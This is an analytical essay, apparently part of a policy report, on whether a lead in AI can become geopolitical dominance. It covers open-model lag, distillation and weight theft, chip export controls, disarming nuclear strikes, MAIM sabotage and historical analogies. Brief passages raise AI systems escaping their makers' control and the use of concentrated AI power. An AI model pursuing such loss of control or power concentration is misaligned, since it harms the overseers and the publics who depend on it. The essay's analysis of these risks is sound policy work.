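| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4–6 months |
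| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6–7 months |

As Raschka acknowledges, the true lag is longer than his figure if companies use better models privately before selling them. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

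Developers can also remove abilities before they publish a model. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) before releasing the weights. A state that relies on downloads gets only what the developer chooses to release, while the developer's own government might obtain the full version.

The value of a few months' lead depends on how the leader uses it. The organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that a downloadable model with strong skills of the same kind was available about five months later. Defenders had a real head start, but a follower can learn even from their repairs. In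 a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by analysing security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Distillation, theft and people

Distillation works even on a closed model, because a developer needs only the model's answers, not its weights. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes how Stanford researchers in 2023 spent $600 to produce a model that followed instructions about as well as one that had cost $82,000 to train. The $600 figure understates the cost of distillation, because the team began with Meta's Llama, which Meta had already paid to train, and taught it with answers from an OpenAI model.

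In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, 2026). They say these Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, partly through resellers that hide customers' locations. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. The savings are plausible, since ten billion tokens of answers cost $250,000 at $25 per million, whereas Elbaum puts the compute for training a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

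The advisory is less convincing about how much distillation contributed to each Chinese model, because it does not measure this. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1 first came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions.

Moonshot says the improvement in Kimi K3 came mainly from its own technical inventions. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is weak evidence for Moonshot's account, because K3.1 Pro builds on the same base as K3. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as the agencies claim, K3.1 Pro would have inherited the benefit. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can invent a better design and also train it on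 a rival's answers.

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it has trouble putting the follower ahead because it requires a better model to learn from. The follower also needs access to that model. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before their public release, which would delay copying but also reduce the developers' sales. The three agencies suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers. This would be cheaper, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

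Stealing the weights would remove a rival's lag. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. But leading developers replace their best models within months, so to keep up, the thief would have to steal again or be good enough at AI research to improve the stolen model alone.

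Researchers also spread methods by publishing them and changing jobs. The number of AI papers posted each year on the main preprint server rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute article. Davidson thinks that OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its results improved with more computing power.

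China depends less on foreign-trained staff than it used to. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors were educated at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Visa rules and secrecy at American companies would do little to stop these researchers from working out a method themselves.

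### What chip export controls can do

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Elbaum argues that these controls are not enough, because distillation lets followers train good models with less compute. He is probably right about training, but the controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run, however it obtained the model.

US export controls on AI chips have had large gaps. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest GPU clusters mainly used chips of that generation. Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

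A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this second gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

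Such a delay would matter even if each new model were as close to the leaders as before. Suppose Moonshot releases a model every six months, each two months behind the leaders. Its lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release, averaging five. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to 14 months and average eight. This is a worst-case forecast, and it is too early to know what the rule will do. The rule could also force Moonshot to run fewer copies for customers, since the company could no longer rent those chips for inference either.

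Supporters of chip controls can point to how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. As long as it triples each year, a country that gets no new chips for a year loses two-thirds of its share. Controls also affect every Chinese developer at once, however good its methods are, whereas each American company has to defend its own models against distillation.

Critics answer that controls give the other side a reason to stop relying on American chips. Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and Chinese developers have to learn to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek built R1 while severely short of compute, and other Chinese companies used its methods within months. Pruet and colleagues mention an earlier case, in which Germany relied on natural saltpetre for explosives until the invention of the Haber-Bosch process allowed its factories to make a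 substitute.

Whether to restrict chip exports to China depends largely on how soon AI labour will matter. Building a chip industry takes years, partly because few companies understand the equipment. If AI is going to change the balance of power by 2030, controls could keep China short of AI workers at that point. If the change takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, China may have its own supply of chips by then, and American companies will have lost a large market. Sytsma's simulations of denial do not resolve the question, because they tested a follower restricting a leader, and here the leader would be restricting the follower.

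### Whether faster progress outruns copying

Davidson expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. AI workers are most valuable when they have factories, machines and people to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, an American company might sell AI labour to a German manufacturer, and the AI would show the German staff how to build better robots with their existing machines. The new factories would be in Germany, where local engineers could study them and the government could tax them. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might also lose customers to Chinese competitors.

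Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, replied that copying happens at human speed, because engineers need months or years to take a new machine apart, understand it and build their own. If AI made progress in the leading country 100 times faster, a six-month delay would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone finished it.

Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks. Today thousands of employees know how a leading model works, and any of them could talk, change jobs or spy for another country. If AI workers did all the research, no human would need to know the important details. The AI workers' owner could control what each copy sends out far more easily than it can control an industry full of people. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would also make the leader harder to hack.

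Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought most technology spreads in other ways, such as through products and publications. He also objected that followers would have AI too, and saw no reason why it should speed up invention more than imitation, since a copier starts with the finished product or at least some clues. Kokotajlo answered that this argument holds only if the two sides have similar AI, because a follower six months behind during very rapid progress would be copying with far weaker AI.

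Davidson accepts much of this. He guesses that, at the pace of AI 2027, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times more researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. But he expects the rapid improvement in software to end eventually, after which followers would get equally good AI. If the leader still needed years to build up its industry, followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would build factories during the burst of software progress and might sabotage its rivals to prolong its lead.

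Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about companies that the leader cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML. Davidson points out that ASML keeps important knowledge in its employees' heads and on computers with no internet connection. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a leader with superintelligent AI could buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead.

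Kokotajlo's argument is persuasive if progress becomes 100 times faster and only one country has the AI responsible. Neither condition holds now. Open models are only months behind, and progress is still slow enough for followers to study each release. Anthropic's employees supervise all of its AI research, so they still know things that a rival would like to learn. AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own group, also rates very fast progress as less likely than before in its latest forecasting model. Davidson's account fits the evidence better for now, but that could change quickly if AI took over research completely.

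### States with few chips

Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI compute. A country with just 0.1% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 would have had about 16,000 H100-equivalents. At the rates estimated earlier, that could run 100,000 to 240,000 digital workers, far more than most intelligence agencies employ. A great power could have hundreds of times as many, but its research would not be hundreds of times faster if adding digital workers brings diminishing returns, as adding human researchers does.

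AI also helps with weapons that do not need a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware match leading models within a year. A drone that uses such a model to find its target can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link. Pruet and colleagues note that the war in Ukraine has cast doubt on whether large, expensive weapons can survive attacks that combine drones with digital operations. Cheap drones could therefore help a weaker state defend itself against a stronger one, although the stronger state can probably build more of them.

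Small states have less control over their supply of AI labour. A state that rents it from an American company can lose it overnight, as every customer of Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in June 2026. A state can keep using a model it has downloaded, but the developer might not publish the next one. It could also buy its own chips, but they would soon be a much smaller share of the world's stock, and spending the money on air defence might do more for its security.

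The outlook for these states depends on how much compute the most important abilities require. Pruet and colleagues warn that if AI needs vastly more compute to accelerate science than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will be able to build such AI. Other countries would then risk military irrelevance unless they could secure an international agreement. If the necessary compute is cheap, small states could keep up, but small groups that wanted to develop dangerous weapons could get the same abilities.

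## Whether a lead can become dominance

The fifth premise holds only if a state with a lasting lead in AI labour can coerce its rivals or rule them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a position a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The leader's technology and other strengths must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* applies this definition to states.

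A military edge can fall far short of dominance, because an army that would win any war may still be unable to stop its enemy from destroying several cities first. Greater wealth can also fall short. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, a much wider gap than the hundredfold one in Sytsma's simulations, yet a few dozen nuclear warheads make invading North Korea extremely dangerous. A state that could dominate others also might not want to.

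*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals in most ways, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but those rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition.

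### The case for a decisive lead

In the original version of the argument, one project's AI improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo summarised the usual objection that sudden jumps in technology are rare, other projects will be only slightly behind, and weaker states can form coalitions against the leader. Kokotajlo thinks a lead can be decisive even without a sudden jump. In discussing AI 2027, he argued that a few months' lead could equal decades of ordinary progress if research moved fast enough.

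In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months in AI could give a state a decisive military advantage. He expects AI to automate AI research, so that a lead this short could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. The leader could then put a billion superintelligent AI scientists to work on weapons, while robot factories built more robot factories and produced millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could probably destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress, but thinks a decisive advantage wouldn't require "godlike advances".

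The billion scientists would be expensive at first. An hour's work at $7.50 is within Epoch AI's price range for routine debugging in 2025. At that price, a billion AI workers running around the clock would cost about $66 trillion a year, more than half of world output. Falling prices could make routine labour on this scale affordable fairly soon, but superintelligent research would presumably start at a much higher price.

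Expanding the factories is a harder problem. A country that builds 1,000 interceptors a year would have to double its production ten times to build a million a year. That would take ten months if its factories doubled every month. If they doubled every year, the initial rate Davidson originally expected, it would take ten years, and a rival could do a great deal in that time.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

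Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after an attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how each superpower in the Cold War could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other. To escape that threat, the state leading in AI would have to succeed at several tasks at about the same time.

| Task | What AI workers could supply | What else the leader would need |
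|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Sensor designs, better separation of signals from noise | Sensors across the patrol areas, trials at sea |
| Find mobile missile launchers | Constant searches of images, predictions of movements | Frequent coverage, weapons that arrive before the launchers move |
| Disable command | Software flaws, forged messages | Access to isolated networks |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Better guidance, cheaper designs | Factories, launch sites, realistic tests |

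Extra research labour would help with every row, but mostly with design and analysis. The leading state would also need equipment in the right places, and it could never rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy.

The attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the leader intercepts each surviving one independently.

| Destroyed before launch | Share of the rest intercepted | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
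|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 96% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 27% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |

Real failures would probably come in groups. If the rival splits its 300 warheads evenly among five submarines and the leader fails to destroy one submarine, 60 warheads survive, and six get through if the leader intercepts 90%. The interceptors could also share a flaw that only a real attack would reveal, particularly if copies of one model designed and checked them all.

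In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. Some states plan to launch on warning, firing their missiles before the incoming ones land. pimpale discusses ways around this, including stealthy weapons, cyberattacks and interference with warning channels. The defender could enlarge its arsenal, keep it on higher alert or find allies, but an attacker with better AI could counter these measures faster than the defender could adopt them. pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike once it had a sufficient lead in AI.

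The leader would have to keep its lead for all of that time, and the best open-weight models now trail by only months. In some cases, the defender's measures also take fewer resources than the attacker's. For example, moving a launcher more often takes little effort, but the attacker has to track every move.

Sceptics' main argument is that networks can be isolated. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that states can air-gap nuclear command systems, keeping them physically separate from outside networks. It also considers a speculative attack in which tiny drones jam missile launch mechanisms with small explosions, and says that dozens of warheads might still survive. By the arithmetic above, if 30 warheads survived, at least one would probably get through even against a 90% interception rate.

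*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar argument about cyberwar in general. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but still did not disable Ukrainian society. Air gaps can be crossed, as when the Stuxnet program reached isolated Iranian centrifuges in the 2000s, probably on infected USB drives. But Stuxnet damaged machines over months, whereas a disarming strike would have to disable a whole command system within minutes.

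The evidence favours the sceptics for the near future. An attacker has to defeat every part of a nuclear force, because the defender can retaliate with any part that survives. The question is much more open over several decades, especially for states that rely on submarines.

### The submarine example

Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia treat missile submarines as central to their deterrents. Britain has no other nuclear force. In their example, undersea sensing would advance ten times faster from 2030 and by 2035 would reach the level once expected around 2080, when the last Columbia-class submarine would retire.

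That last submarine would be vulnerable even if progress were much slower. At three times the normal pace, sensing would reach the 2080 level in about 2047. At twice the normal pace, it would do so in 2055, when the submarine would still have 25 years to serve, so navies would have to worry even if the pace only doubled.

These dates measure scientific progress and do not show when anyone could find a submarine. One possible method is to detect the small magnetic disturbance from its metal hull. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances but must be kept very cold. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make the sensors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is starting to show promise in the search for these materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

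Even with better sensors, a navy would have a lot of ocean to cover. A hull's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be a thousand times more sensitive to detect it ten times farther away. If each sensor can detect a submarine within one kilometre, covering a patrol area of five million square kilometres takes about 1.6 million sensors. At ten kilometres it takes about 16,000, which a rich navy might afford. But the ocean's natural magnetic noise could make the longer range impossible, and the submarine's owner could destroy sensors, use decoys or patrol in guarded coastal waters.

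An attacker would also have to follow every submarine at once and sink them all before any could fire. A navy could lose some confidence in its submarines long before that became possible, and it might respond by building more land-based missiles or keeping them ready to launch. Generous and colleagues argue that the current US defence programme, which predates capable AI, cannot preserve national security by itself. The submarine example supports their argument, because a state that waited for proof that its submarines could be detected would have no time to replace them.

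### Sabotage as deterrence

A follower that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to act before that happens. It could steal the leader's model, enlarge its arsenal, join with other states, or sabotage or bomb the leader's computers. The belief that a decisive advantage is coming could therefore start a war, even if the sceptics are right that no state can gain one.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to keep relations between AI powers stable. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalating as far as missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that AI powers are already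 in roughly this position. They want states to make it safer by announcing how they would escalate, allowing some inspection of data centres and building those centres far from cities.

Detection is a serious weakness of MAIM. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a dangerous model. An important new training method might not need any new buildings. Spies inside AI companies could help, but a company that used AI workers to do its research would have fewer people who could be recruited as spies.

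The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. A rival government would have to decide whether AI leading 25%, 50% or 90% of research justified sabotage, and the leader could move past each figure in steps too small to provoke a response. Setting the threshold too low would lead states to attack ordinary commercial projects, but waiting for a higher figure might make an attack too late.

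A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is also hard to believe. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This suggests that data centres are hard to protect, but neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. An attack might also achieve little. If the leader's stock of chips triples each year, destroying half of it sets the leader back less than eight months, and the AI's weights may survive on a backup drive. A rival could attack again, but each attack would raise the risk of general war.

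The first premise behind MAIM is roughly that China would see an American superintelligence as a grave threat. IAPS gives this about a 70% chance of being true, because it expects China's understanding of AI to grow. For MAIM to work, the threat of sabotage must also be believable and the leading state must back down, so the chance that it works must be lower than 70%. MAIM seems more convincing as a warning about what frightened states might do than as a reliable way to keep the peace.

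### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons against it. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, China and Russia would also understand it, would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it before it was finished.

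The leader could escape this danger if its rivals failed to see the project's importance, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals believed they could win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. A project that needs huge data centres would be hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the leader cannot be sure that it will.

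A state that avoided war would still face two other dangers. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten its makers, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people who commanded the system could use it to override elections and courts at home. If a state had an 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers (war, loss of control and concentrated power), it would have about a 51% chance of avoiding them all.

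Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Each should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. But if racing alone is worth 4, each should race whatever the other does. Advocates of racing in effect value racing alone at 4, while Katzke and Futerman believe that the three dangers reduce its value to 2.

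Inspections could raise trust, and Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation is the weakest part of their case, because in 2026 companies sell their leading models to the public and also use them for research, often on the same kinds of chips. Inspectors would need a threshold for when a commercial project becomes a forbidden one, and setting it would be much the same problem as setting a threshold for sabotage. Each side would also need a way to punish cheating without starting the war the agreement was meant to prevent.

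The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. A government that wants better AI for its economy and army, but does not expect to disarm other states, can accept the whole argument and keep developing AI.

### Gradual and sudden gains

A follower's reasons to strike depend heavily on how fast the leader's advantage grows. Pruet and colleagues consider a follower that must choose between attacking and waiting. They compare a world in which AI improves gradually with one in which it improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage.

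Suppose the follower values its present position at 100. If it attacks the leader's project, it loses 20 through retaliation and has an even chance of ending the threat. If AI would gradually reduce the value of its position by 10, the follower loses 10 by waiting and an average of 25 by attacking (20 plus half of 10), so it does better to wait. If there is instead a 60% chance that a sudden breakthrough would leave it with nothing, it loses an average of 60 by waiting and 50 by attacking (20 plus half of 60), so it does better to attack. If it would lose 40 through retaliation instead of 20, it would do better to wait in both cases, so a leader can reduce the danger by increasing what an attacker would lose.

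Gradual progress also lets the follower wait for evidence, copy what works and prepare defences. But its losses may add up without any single year's loss being large enough to justify war. A follower that lost 5% of its remaining position each year would have lost 64% after twenty years. A government that foresaw this might attack early, though it would also have twenty years to find an alternative to war.

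Pruet and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. AI's recent advances in finding software flaws fit this description. A state that is behind in AI could fear for its military networks while still matching the leader in submarines and missiles. Repairing those networks would usually make more sense than bombing the leader's data centres.

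Specialists disagree about whether faster progress would make the world more dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other. She thinks faster development could improve stability by shortening that period. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that fast development already makes companies cut corners and could lead to accidents or war. Kreps's argument is strongest if the arrival of AGI would make clear which states have which capabilities. If AGI arrives by degrees, reaching it sooner may only move the ambiguity to a period when the systems are more powerful.

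A state could also prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. A state that spread its computing over many sites and kept its nuclear forces hard to find would have less reason to strike first, and its rival would have less to gain from striking it. Unlike sabotage, the strategy does not require anyone to recognise when AI becomes decisive, which is a large practical advantage.

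### What the CNAS study found

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes assumed, rather than predicted, that AGI was imminent or already existed, and used the history of US–China rivalry for what he called "informed speculation" about the results.

His main finding is that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state that had it would need to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this would not work. Stokes identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

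- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

The leading state could lose control of its AI workers or face political upheaval at home. Either could weaken it, so it might gain power in one way while losing it in another.

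Stokes then considers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if AGI does not arrive at a clear, observable moment. He also finds that AGI is becoming more important in Chinese policy but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's. That could change if the United States openly declared that it was racing to build AGI.

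The study became known mainly for raising the option of military strikes, as in the headline of The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Stokes thought cyberattacks on an AGI project might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes called bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He instead recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and wanted the country to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI.

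American officials have already rehearsed a similar crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advising the president learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Such exercises help show what intelligence a president would want. But Beijing can plan attacks on American data centres for the same reasons, and news of either side's plans could make the other more nervous.

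Other American analysts see less need for such measures. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence would keep the United States secure even if China pursued dominance in AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if a state built it into its military capabilities. Both views are closer to Stokes's main finding than the headlines were.

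### Whether an agreement exists

No agreement between the United States and China limits the size of a lead in AI or rules out attacks on the other side's AI projects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), Ferguson saw little sign of such an agreement. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which Stokes considered an improvement.

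Critics of arms control doubt that an agreement would bind both sides equally. The American National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China wants a treaty because it intends to cheat, while courts would make American companies comply. This is a reason to insist on inspection, but it does not rule out a useful agreement. Some contributors to the 2025 Perry World House volume also consider traditional arms control unsuitable for AGI. One proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

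States might find it easier to protect their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons directly. Katzke and Futerman point to a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to reduce the incentive for a first strike by favouring weapons that could survive one. A modern version could limit missile interceptors or sensor networks in submarine patrol areas. Inspectors can count interceptors more easily than they can judge what a data centre is training. Such limits would also still matter if AI research continued at full speed.

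## Comparison with earlier strategic technologies

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that officials and experts often compare the possible arrival of superintelligent AI with the birth of nuclear weapons. The comparison is appealing because the United States was once the only country with the atomic bomb. Steam engines, electricity, code-breaking machines and recruited scientists may be better comparisons, since copyable AI labour is a workforce rather than a weapon.

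Six properties of a strategic technology matter in every case: how much one more unit cost, which input was scarce, how long rivals took to match it, how it gave states power, how much outsiders could see, and whether it helped to make its own successor.

### Nuclear weapons

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a US intelligence report, circulated only months before the Soviet test, that gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

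The scarce input for the first atomic bombs was plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The plants that made them took more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget of roughly $2 billion. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build a reactor before they could copy it. A thief with an AI model's weights would also need chips to run the model. Nobody sold plutonium, but the thief could rent some chips within days.

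The United States could compel the Soviet Union to do very little with its monopoly on nuclear weapons. While the monopoly lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. It also rejected the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for such control between July 1944 and June 1946, none of which took effect.

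The United States struggled to coerce the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, partly because it had few bombs. It had about 13 in 1947, and its propeller-driven bombers were vulnerable to the new jet fighters. By 1949 it had about 170, but the monopoly was ending. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. A state with the first AI able to match top experts might also have too few copies to coerce anyone, but if it already had the chips, it could add copies much faster than the United States added bombs.

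Nuclear tests are hard to hide because they release debris, which American aircraft collected within days of the first Soviet test in 1949. Training a much better AI model leaves no such trace.

The clearest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI can help design its successors. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb as its trigger, but people had to design it, whereas AI already leads about a quarter of the research at one of its leading developers. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which Asterisk treats as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies always spread. This is weak reassurance about AI, because companies publish model weights and sell AI chips by the million.

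### British steam and factory industry

James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use in 1776. Each additional engine required iron, coal and mechanics who could build and maintain it, so Britain's industrial workforce grew over generations. The resulting wealth paid for a large navy, and in the Opium War of 1839–42 armed steamships could attack far up Chinese rivers.

Tom Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world draws on an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that share at 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9% in 1870, which is only a threefold rise. His estimates give an eightfold rise if measured from 1500, long before steam engines. Britain's share of world manufacturing grew faster, rising about tenfold from 1.9% in 1750 to 19.9% in 1860, according to estimates by another economic historian,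 Paul Bairoch. All the early figures are rough.

The correction matters because Davidson's argument requires the United States to produce more than half of world output. Between 1700 and 1870, the ratio of British to foreign output rose by a factor of about 3.3. The same increase today would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 53%, barely more than half, whereas an eightfold increase would take it to 73%.

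Britain tried to keep its methods at home by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of cotton-spinning machines, and soon had them running in Rhode Island. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industry was 50% more productive per worker than British industry by 1870 and twice as productive by 1914. The United States overtook Britain in income per head by the start of the twentieth century. *British Economic Growth and Development* attributes this more to workers moving out of farming and to improvements in services than to any change in relative factory productivity.

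The analogy between steam power and AI fails because engineers still had to think of each improvement to the steam engine. Existing engines helped by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal and by driving the machine tools that made parts for better engines. But if engineers took ten years to design a better engine, owning a thousand engines would not have reduced that to one year.

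### Electricity and the importance of spreading a technology

Thomas Edison opened a power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Once a town had a power station and wires, adding another motor was cheap, but factories lacked a layout that made good use of motors, and engineers who could design one.

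The spread of electricity also depended on other inventions. Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that electricity spread through manufacturing only after the steam turbine was introduced, about a decade after the dynamo. Germany and Britain had power stations within a few years of the United States, so an early start gave no country a long monopoly. Countries differed much more in how well they used the technology than in when they first had it.

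In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, faster than its rivals. Many other accounts of great powers focus on who invents the most important new products. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at using machine-based production across its industries. In the 1980s, Japan challenged American companies in semiconductors and consumer electronics, but the United States made wider use of computers.

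Simple arithmetic supports Ding's emphasis on how fast a technology spreads. Suppose a technology makes an economy 50% more productive once everyone uses it. State A starts first and spreads it at a steady rate over 30 years. State B starts two years later and does the same over ten. Ten years after A's start, A is 17% more productive and B is 40% more productive. But in an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that his book explains how technology could have given Britain its lead in productivity, and does not claim to explain everything about how it became a great power.

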